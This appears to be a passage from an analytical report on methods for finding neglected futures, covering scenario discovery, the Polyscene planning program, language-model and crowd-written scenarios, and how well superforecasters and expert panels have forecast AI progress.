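Water planners have used the method more than most. Groves and Lempert (2007) applied it to water management in California in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*. A larger example, included in *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning*, is the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manage the river together, began to study whether it could meet the states' needs until 2060.

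The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios of water demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. They simulated the river month by month in each one.

Scenario discovery defined scenarios by the conditions under which the system failed, whereas a traditional exercise might have written a story for each of the six levels of demand. The states on the lower river were vulnerable when the long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. Neither condition concerns demand. The study named this scenario "Low Historical Supply" because such flows had occurred in the historical record. For the states upriver, the dangerous flows appeared only in projections of the future climate, and the study named that scenario "Declining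 Supply".

A repeat of an old drought is a familiar scenario, but the search showed that it would be enough to make the existing plan fail, and it gave planners a threshold to watch for. The study then tested four packages of measures, such as conservation and desalination, which a simulated manager introduced step by step as reservoirs or river flows fell below set levels.

Other organisations may find it hard to copy this. The National Research Council's *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (2012) lists several obstacles, including unfamiliar statistics and the need to adapt existing models to run many more times than usual. Managers may also find the resulting scenarios hard to understand, as those at the Californian water agency did.

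### What a simulation leaves out

In a simulation, a plan can fail only in ways the designers made possible. If the ministry's model has no variable for employers refusing to recognise the new qualifications, no number of runs will reveal that problem. The definition of failure can also cause the search to miss futures. If failure means a long waiting list, a run in which people give up looking for work counts as a success because the list is short.

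In *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, Lempert (2013) proposes treating scenarios as concise summaries of what makes a proposed policy vulnerable. This gives a clear reason to include one future and leave out another, but the search then depends on policies that somebody has already proposed.

The results also depend on how analysts choose the values for each run. They often treat every value in a range as equally likely and let each factor vary independently. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* tests these assumptions on the Colorado and warns that they can affect which factors look important and which policies look robust. In the ministry's example, companies might adopt AI fastest just when schools are losing teachers to better-paid jobs in industry. The dangerous combination would then be much more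 common in reality than in the 1,000 runs. For the same reason, failure in 10 per cent of runs does not imply a 10 per cent chance of failure in reality.

These problems would be worse for most questions about AI. River models are based on a long record of measured flows, but a model of competition between AI developers would have to include guesses about how companies and governments respond to one another. Varying those guesses from run to run is better than fixing them, but analysts can vary only the ones they have written into the model.

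### Chaining events together

Planning programs normally look for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a planning program of the same name that has no goal and instead looks for every outcome that a limited number of events can produce.

The analyst first writes a model of the subject that lists the actors and their goals, the starting situation, and the permitted events. Each event has conditions that must hold before it can happen and changes that follow from it. The analyst also chooses the parameters whose final values distinguish one scenario from another, and sets the maximum number of events a scenario may contain.

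A chain of events has to pass several tests to count as a scenario:

- No state along the way contains two values that the analyst has declared incompatible.
- Something the organisation cares about ends up different from how it began.
- The outcome differs from the one the organisation expects.
- Each actor's moves serve its own aims, directly or through later events, or respond to another actor.
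- The events form one connected story.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a small model of the 1973 oil crisis. It has five events: war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally, the oil cartel imposes an embargo, the cartel splits, and the American economy grows. With at most three events, there are 14 possible chains, including one in which nothing happens. Ten contain a war or a split that leads to nothing else, and two more leave America's ability to buy oil unchanged. The remaining two are a war followed by resupply and then an embargo, and a split followed by growth. With up to four events, the program can also reach a future in which there is a war and the cartel has split.

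Polyscene returns one scenario for each outcome it can reach and does not rank them by likelihood, so an outcome that experts think unlikely is as visible as any other, provided it fits the budget. IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, an earlier planning program, favors plans made up of more likely events, which can hide an outcome whose likelihood has been underestimated.

The budget also filters out some futures. Every event counts equally, so a budget of five excludes a future that requires eight ordinary events but allows one that requires three extraordinary events. The number of events a future requires depends partly on how finely the analyst has divided them.

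### Polyscene's test on wars

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program by starting it from 1 January 2021 and comparing the results with events over the next five years. Their model of conflict covers China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. It has 65 types of event, based on a standard classification of political news. The six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes.

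Limited to five events, the program reached eight outcomes, five with one war and three with two. Only five pairs of countries fought in these outcomes. Three of those pairs also went to war in reality: Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel, and Iran–United States. The other two, Iran–Ukraine and Russia–United States, did not. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in the scenarios fought each other in reality.

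The program's search added only modestly to what the news had already shown. Before the search began, a script had classified relations between the countries from news reports in the last week of 2020. It rated seven of the 15 pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that later fought. Anyone could have listed those seven without a planning program. Five pairs chosen at random from the seven would include all three wars about 29 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for five chosen from all 15.

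The scenarios also match reality less closely if the whole outcome has to be right. Only one of the eight outcomes, war between Russia and Ukraine and peace everywhere else, matched the state of the six countries exactly. In June 2025 all three wars were under way. No scenario contained that combination, even when Abdelwahed and colleagues raised the budget to seven events.

Some of the stories are also odd. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support, although Iran starts out hostile to Ukraine in the model. A planner preparing for that war would learn more from the outcome than from the events leading up to it.

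### Polyscene's test on shipping

The second model covers disruptions to four shipping routes. Its 17 types of event include accidents, attacks on ships, drought and late deliveries. The program recorded whether the route was closed, whether container lines had diverted their ships, and whether a manufacturer had stopped a production line.

| Route | What happened | In the scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
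| Suez Canal | The ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal in March 2021, and some ships diverted | Yes, but not counted as a success |
| Suez Canal | Container lines diverted from the Red Sea from December 2023 | Yes |
| Suez Canal | Diversions led several European factories to stop production in January 2024 | No |
| Panama Canal | Drought led Maersk to move one service's cargo by rail from January 2024 | Yes, but with a different cause and response |
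| Baltimore | A ship hit a bridge in March 2024, which closed the port and diverted ships | Yes |
| Strait of Hormuz | No closure, diversion or production stop | No, because the program excludes the expected outcome |

The Suez successes were almost guaranteed. Three yes/no parameters give eight combinations. Polyscene excluded the one where nothing changes and never reached the four where a production line stops. It returned the other three: closure, diversion, or both. Any disruption of the canal that did not stop a production line therefore had to match one of its scenarios.

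The program missed the stopped factories, which were a harder test. In the model, a stop requires at least six events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the manufacturer's stock. Each late delivery counts as one event, however long the delay. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that a larger budget could reach a stop but would take more processing time. Yet their results still show three outcomes with a budget of seven, and the Suez run with a budget of five took less than a tenth of a second. How they divided up the events seems to have been a bigger obstacle than computing time.

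Keeping only one scenario per outcome also loses information. Polyscene reached the Red Sea diversion through a blocked canal that the authorities later cleared, but in reality attacks on ships drove the shipping lines away. The model includes attacks, so it may well have allowed a more accurate scenario, but the program returns only one for each outcome. A week-long accident and a two-year campaign of attacks require very different preparations. Abdelwahed and colleagues plan to let analysts choose which scenario represents an outcome, which would help if they could also see the alternatives.

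### How much could hindsight have helped?

The researchers built these models in 2026, when they already knew what had happened. As precautions, they used news from 2020 to set the thresholds for classifying relations between countries, and took their shipping events from literature published before 2021. They also did not count the *Ever Given* as a success, because they had used it to set the threshold for a closed canal. They present the comparison as an illustration, not as a standalone test.

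The choice of countries is the most obvious way hindsight could have influenced the results. Five of the six fought in at least one of the three wars, and a researcher choosing in January 2021 might have picked a different six. The list leaves out India and Pakistan, which exchanged strikes in May 2025, so the program could not have found that conflict.

The researchers also filled in some tables by hand, including which countries could strike which others and which states were "revisionist", meaning they wanted to change the existing order. It would be hard to decide in 2026 which states are revisionist without thinking of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The definition of war also helped, because it was looser for scoring the results than for setting the starting point. At the start, two countries counted as at war only if news reports recorded at least 280 uses of force by each side in a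 week. For scoring, the researchers counted any exchange of strikes, including the three days of fighting between Iran and the United States.

The test therefore cannot separate what the program found from what the researchers knew, though this doesn't imply that they adjusted the model to get the right answers. If somebody else chose the countries and the researchers published scenarios for the next five years, nobody could know the outcomes in advance.

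An analyst could use the same program for AI. The actors might be developers and governments, and the events might include releasing a model's weights, restricting chip exports or signing a safety agreement. Listing the events would be the hard part. The researchers had a ready-made classification for conflict, but for shipping they assembled their own list from several sources and left out moving cargo across Panama by rail. A list of AI events assembled this way would probably have similar gaps, and the program would leave out every future that depended on a missing event.

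### Asking a language model

A language model can write a scenario without being given a list of events. It predicts the text piece by piece from the request and what it has written so far, and it can draw on anything in its training data, from central bank reports to science fiction. As a result, it is much easier to use than a simulation or a planner, but users will find it much harder to tell what it has left out.

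Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, describe a long-running debate about whether such models can go beyond their training data. They report that outputs seem to reflect interpolation (filling in between known examples) and can quickly get worse far from the data.

Interpolation can still be useful in a search. Every cell in Zwicky's tables combined familiar parts, and some of the combinations were new. A language model could similarly fill in an excluded combination, such as by describing how AI progress might stay fast with hundreds of small developers. It is less likely to supply a missing parameter that few people have written about.

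How often a model produces a scenario matters, as well as whether the scenario is new. A model trained on a thousand stories about machines seizing power and three about insurers deciding which AI systems anyone may use will tend to write about machines seizing power. If the insurance story has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each time someone asks for a scenario, a batch of 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of including it, and somebody would still have to notice it among the rest.

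Asking a second model helps only if it tends to produce different scenarios. If it has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the insurance story, using both models is no more likely to turn up the story than running one of them twice as often. If its chance is 1 in 50, then 50 of its scenarios are about as likely to include the story as 1,000 from the first model. Developers train their models on a lot of the same text, so there is reason to expect some overlap, but only comparing the models' scenarios could show how much.

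*From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites research in which help from language models made people's forecasts 23 per cent more accurate without making them less diverse. This is encouraging, but the participants were answering questions that someone else had written. Two people can give very different probabilities for an event and still overlook the same alternatives to it.

Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that scenarios written by language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves, and that invented facts make them less credible. They have an interest in comparing language models unfavorably with their own program, which guarantees that every event is possible under its rules. The research they cite on incoherent storytelling also dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Even so, readers can miss a contradiction in a fluent story that would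 be obvious in a table, so anyone using a language model should list the parameter values that each story assumes and check them separately.

### Asking more people

Researchers can also widen a search by asking many more people to write. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, did this with an online survey on how generative AI might harm the news. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 technology developers and 52 content creators, all residents of the European Union. The study draws on 119 respondents.

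Each person wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future in their own society. The main character had to belong to the writer's group. The researchers asked for stories that were creative, specific, believable and plausible, and paid a £2 bonus for the best 10 per cent. They then sorted the stories by theme and compared the groups, which saw the same technology from different perspectives.

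With this method, nobody can dominate the discussion, as can happen in a workshop. It also reaches people whom workshop organisers rarely invite. Kieslich and colleagues point out that most assessments of AI's effects rely on experts or published research. A newspaper reader may know nothing about how a model works but still know what it would be like to stop trusting photographs. The participants wrote only about 36,000 words in total, so a small team could read everything.

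The instructions still narrowed the search. Participants had to write about harm, in the news, five years from now, so a story about a benefit that later became a problem would not have fit easily. Before writing, they read a description of generative AI that listed inaccuracy, poor attribution and bias among its limitations. If many of their stories dealt with bias, it would be hard to tell whether they had thought of it themselves.

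The same instructions would make a good test for language models. Researchers could ask several models for 119 stories each, mix them with the human ones, and have people sort them all by theme without knowing the source of each story. They could count the themes that only people, or only one model, had produced. The models would need to be older than the study, or the topic would have to change, because newer models may have been trained on the study's findings.

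### Making machine-written scenarios differ

The simplest way to get more variety is to ask for it. For example, a user can ask for twenty scenarios at once, each with a different cause, instead of making the same request twenty times. The model's earlier answers are then part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. But it may make only superficial changes, such as moving the same cyberattack from a bank to a hospital to a power station.

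Specifying in advance how the stories should differ gives the user more control. For example, each request could give the model a different one of the 210 combinations left in the Centre for Future Generations' table and require a story that fits it. No two stories would then share the same nine values. The model might still fill in the details with the events it tends to produce most often, and this method wouldn't add any parameters that the table lacks.

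Debate between models is meant to make scenarios more plausible as well as more varied. One model writes a scenario, another looks for a step that could not happen or a cause the writer has ignored, and the first revises it. This resembles a red team exercise in which the planners can respond. However, a critic that attacks whatever looks implausible may push every story back towards the familiar, so it would be safer to keep the first draft along with the revised one. The simulated debate in Ross and Ross's study doesn't show whether argument widens the range of views.

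An automatic novelty check compares each new scenario with those already collected. A program usually converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures how close the lists are, and rejects a scenario that is too close to an earlier one. This can quickly remove near-copies from thousands of drafts. But it may treat two accounts of the same events as different because one is a news report and the other a diary, or reject an important variation because most of the wording matches. Polyscene avoids this problem by comparing outcomes on chosen parameters, but it then treats an accident and a campaign of attacks with the same outcomes as the same future. A high novelty score also doesn't make a scenario plausible or useful, and the user still has to choose a varied final set.

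Language models may be more useful for finding parts of a scenario than for writing whole ones. Feldkamp and colleagues describe research in which language models turned written descriptions into simulation models and identified feedback loops, where an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. They add that performance may depend on extra training and careful instructions. An analyst could ask a language model to read thousands of documents about AI and suggest events or variables, then decide which to add to a planner or a simulation. A language model asked how cargo might cross Panama without the canal would very probably have mentioned the railway, because it is well known. It would be less helpful with an event that hardly anyone has written about.

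## What can superforecasters add, and what do they miss?

Language models and planning programs can produce thousands of futures, but neither can dependably estimate how likely each one is. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, specialise in such estimates, so they can help with outcomes that people have underweighted. They are much less useful for futures that nobody has asked them about, and their probabilities for AI progress have often been too low.

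### How tournaments identify superforecasters

The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Research teams competed to forecast political and economic events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate of them superforecasters.

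*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the current definition of a superforecaster. Most superforecasters were in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a given year of that tournament, and the others earned the title on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

Organisers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

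Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. Forecasters have no reason to exaggerate, because a person who believes the chance is 80 per cent can expect the best score by saying 80 per cent.

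Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which luck would not explain, though the top 2 per cent of any large group will include some people who were merely lucky. The Good Judgment Project also found that short training in probability, working in teams, and giving more weight to people with good records improved accuracy. Most of the tournament's questions had answers within about a year, so these results are much better evidence about forecasting next year's elections than about forecasting AI in 2040.

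### A weak penalty for neglect

The Brier score only slightly penalises forecasters who underweight unlikely outcomes. In the earlier example, a panel gives a 1 per cent chance to AI agents disabling a national payment system when the evidence supports 10 per cent. If 10 per cent is right, an accurate forecaster can expect a score of 0.090 and the panel 0.098. The penalty would be the same for answering 41 per cent when the right answer was 50, but a finance ministry would probably care far more about the panel's mistake.

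The panel may even look better than the accurate forecaster. On five unrelated questions of this kind, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the events happens. The panel would then score 0.0001 on each question and the accurate forecaster 0.01, where lower is better. It takes many such questions to show that a 1 per cent forecast should have been 10 per cent.

### Someone has to write the question

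Forecasters can correct a probability only after someone has named the outcome. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, surveys 339 experts and about 60 superforecasters every month. Its questions come from research papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, the writings of leading AI figures, the institute's earlier work, an academic advisory board, and panelists' suggestions. If none of these sources mentions insurers deciding which AI systems people may use, the panel will not forecast that possibility, however good its forecasters are.

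Forecasting questions also need checkable answers, so organisers tend to choose things that are easy to count. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reviewed an earlier set of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, some of which concerned the computing power of the world's top 500 supercomputers. Scientists mostly use these machines for simulations unrelated to AI. It would be harder to write a checkable question about a ministry whose staff gradually lose the ability to recognise bad advice from AI.

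LEAP's organisers tried to avoid this by asking about whole scenarios, but they wrote the scenarios themselves. Panelists considered three descriptions of AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. None of the three fits well with a world in which AI proves famous theorems but writes dull novels and finds no new cures.

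Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23 per cent and the slow one 28 per cent. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out that the question asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone who expects 23 per cent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario may be almost certain it won't be the most popular choice. The 23 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how likely experts thought rapid progress was.

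### The record on AI since 2022

Superforecasters did badly on AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The organisers asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

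| Outcome | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

If these outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them, so the four misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The tournament's format made the mistake easier to overlook, because participants gave a separate probability for each test, and those answers didn't show how likely they thought it was that AI would improve quickly on all of them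 at once.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

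Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favors such rules. A good score on this test therefore may not show an ability to find neglected futures, since assuming no change outscored most of the forecasters even though it misses every discontinuity.

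Superforecasters' methods may help explain why they underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland describes forecasting what share of American ride-hailing trips would be in driverless cars. Mayland assumed that the share at the end of 2024, 0.27 per cent, would double every year, reaching 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3 per cent by 2027. Mayland then did a premortem, imagining that the forecast was too low because regulators were relaxed and Tesla converted its existing cars, or too high because an accident had led to a backlash. Starting from a measured trend protects forecasters from hype, but it also leads them to treat a sudden break as an exception that needs special evidence.

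Most later comparisons found that forecasters underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This conclusion suits Todd's 2025 argument that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though Todd also admits to having underestimated the pace of progress.

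Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Prieto found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* includes a test on which forecasters overestimated AI's score. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them on technical questions and have done worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. A planner therefore can't correct for these errors by adjusting every AI forecast upward.

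### What the expert panel expected

LEAP's forecasts have also fallen behind events, sometimes within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent, the level expected by the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, and a reader commented that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

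In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's new timelines in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from 20 April to 11 May. One question concerned the longest software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI could complete with 80 per cent success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year. According to the report, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

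The same survey asked about AGI. Panelists forecast when most of them would agree that a commercial AI system could outperform a strong professional at nearly all non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did happen, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047, and experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2039.

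Superforecasters changed their minds more than experts did. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely effect on society by 2040, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in about nine months, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. People who revise their forecasts readily are more useful to a planner who can wait for the revisions than to one who must commit to a policy now.

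### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's own report, *Wave 2* (2025), gives the experts' answers as 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The median superforecaster also gave about 20 per cent for 2030, and Mayland gave 40 per cent.

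On 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven problems. The community behind Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the proof the next day.

The forecast question has not yet resolved because it requires official recognition as well as a proof. The Clay institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem previously solved. Five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably not possible without it. The answer could still be "no" in 2030, four years after the proof.

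An event with a 20 per cent chance can still happen, so one proof does not show that the panel was wrong. The spread of answers is more informative than the median. A quarter of experts gave at least 50 per cent for 2030, and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less. Many of those with high forecasts relied on a statement by the head of Google DeepMind, which press reports linked to a different Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. They were right that AI would help to solve one of the seven problems, but many expected a different problem and a different company. Those with low forecasts often argued that current language models could not be creative enough, which the proof directly contradicts.

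The experts' 10 per cent for 2027 suggests another problem. Many forecasters seem to have overlooked the two-year wait and predicted when AI would find a proof. A "yes" by the end of 2027 required publication by the end of 2025, a few months after the survey. Mayland noticed this and gave 2 per cent.

Small changes in a question's wording can also make it describe a different future. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median answer of December 2035 in mid-2026, though from only 17 forecasters. It requires an AI working independently, whereas Alpöge guided the early stages of the Riemann proof. Another Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), asked only about the next solution, and 230 forecasters put the chance at 38 per cent in November 2025. A planner who wanted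 to know whether AI would transform mathematics could have taken any of these figures as the answer.

### Forecasts that moved by years in a few months

Forecasters outside the panel changed their dates several times during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to 75 per cent. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported only slightly shorter timelines.

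The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Before that, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

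Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so a lot depends on an uncertain number. Croxton (2026) reported later that month, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

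These dates are not directly comparable with LEAP's 2050, because replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every desk-based occupation at an acceptable cost. Even so, a ministry guided only by the panel's median would have had little reason to prepare for 2027, and one that followed the AI Futures Project would have revised its plans repeatedly in a single year. The scenario had been available since April 2025, though its probability had since changed. A ministry that had kept it on file at a low probability would have had less to do in November.

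### What a median hides

Suppose nine forecasters estimate the chance that AI will replace most call-centre workers by 2030. Six answer 2 per cent and three answer 60 per cent. The median is 2 per cent, as it would be if all nine had answered 2. The mean is about 21 per cent, which is far enough from the median to show that the forecasters disagree but is not close to any of their estimates. Readers need the full list to see that a third of the group expects a future that the others have almost ruled out.

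Medians can also be mathematically inconsistent with each other. In the next invented example, three forecasters estimate the probabilities of fast AI progress, control of AI by a few firms, and both together.

| | Fast progress (%) | Few firms (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Second forecaster | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Third forecaster | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| Median | 90 | 90 | 5 |

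The medians are inconsistent even though each row is consistent. If fast progress and control by few firms each have a 90 per cent chance, the chance of both must be at least 80 per cent. A planner who saw only the first two medians would write a scenario with fast progress and few firms, which two of the three forecasters consider very unlikely. The report would omit the futures those two expect, which are fast progress with many firms and slow progress with few.

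Members of real panels disagree enough for this to matter. Murphy and colleagues found that, where panelists could express their uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. In the programming example, a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 per cent by 2030, compared with the median expert's 33. Those higher forecasts were better, but the headline figure didn't show them.

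The date in the title of *AI 2027* caused a similar confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. Both statements can be true when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, but a reader given only the most likely year would plan for an earlier arrival than a reader given only the median.

### Reasons and disagreements as raw material

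Forecasters usually know more than their numbers show. LEAP's organisers also ask them for written reasons, and have analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47 per cent of their explanations, compared with 25 per cent for experts. An analyst looking for scenarios could collect every cause the panelists mention, even those mentioned only once, and ask what the world would look like if each one dominated.

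The panel has tried something close to this. The organisers asked an open-ended question about what might hold back the use of AI. They offered ten $200 prizes for the best answers to that month's survey, and said a winning answer might, for example, name a barrier that few other panelists had mentioned but many would accept on reflection. They then grouped the replies into nine barriers and asked the panel to forecast how important each would be.

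This is one of the few forecasting exercises in which participants could add a parameter. But grouping their replies into nine categories may have lost some of what they added. One category combines at least three different stories that lead to a public backlash: declining intellectual ability, environmental damage and the mental effects of AI companionship. A rare barrier could also be merged into a broader category, and so discarded as a separate candidate, before anyone gave it a probability. The full list of replies would be more useful for finding neglected scenarios than the nine headings.

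Disagreement can show which parameters deserve more attention. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed over how fast AI would improve. Yet many published scenarios vary the pace of progress first, and the OECD's four trajectories to 2030 vary only that. Scenarios that held the pace constant and varied the economy's response might cover more of what experts disagree about.

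Forecasters who disagree also tend to fall into clusters, and an unusual scenario may combine beliefs from different clusters. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to expect higher scores on difficult mathematics tests. It notes that the two beliefs do not have to go together. Someone could expect excellent test results and still think human-level AI is decades away, for instance because tests leave out most of what a job involves. An analyst could ask the few people with such mixed views to write the scenario they have in mind.

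### Conditional trees

Forecasters can also build scenarios step by step, using a conditional tree. An interviewer starts with a distant outcome and asks an expert which earlier events would most change their estimate of it. The expert gives the probability of each event, then says how likely the distant outcome would be if the event happened and if it didn't. The interviewer can repeat this for events further along each branch. Each path through the tree outlines a scenario, with a probability for every step.

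The Forecasting Research Institute tested the method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions whose answers might change people's views on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then gave the conditional forecasts needed to calculate each question's value of information, meaning how much its answer is expected to improve the extinction forecast. Among questions that would resolve in 2030, the average question from the trees was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

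The squared error of the Brier score gives a simple version of such a measure. If p is the current probability of the distant outcome, q is the probability of the earlier event, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the distant outcome with and without that event, then:

Value of information = q(p₁ − p)² + (1 − q)(p₀ − p)²

Suppose the distant outcome has a 10 per cent chance. An earlier event with a 20 per cent chance would raise that to 30 per cent if it happened and lower it to 5 per cent if it didn't. The value of learning whether it happens is the expected squared change in the estimate, 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.010. A second event has a 50 per cent chance and would move the estimate only to 11 or 9 per cent, so its value is 0.0001, a hundredth of the first event's.

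The study shows that experts can produce better questions when somebody asks them what would change their minds. The size of the improvement is less clear, because users of forecasting platforms did not write their questions to shed light on human extinction. The study also had only eight raters.

The measure gives little weight to unlikely events, which is a bigger concern for a search. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening and would raise the probability of the distant outcome from 10 to 60 per cent, its value is only about 0.0025, a quarter of the first event's. If forecasters wrongly gave that event a 1 per cent chance when the right figure was 10, they would also undervalue the question that could reveal their mistake. An analyst should therefore keep a separate list of the events that would change the estimate most if they happened, whatever their probability.

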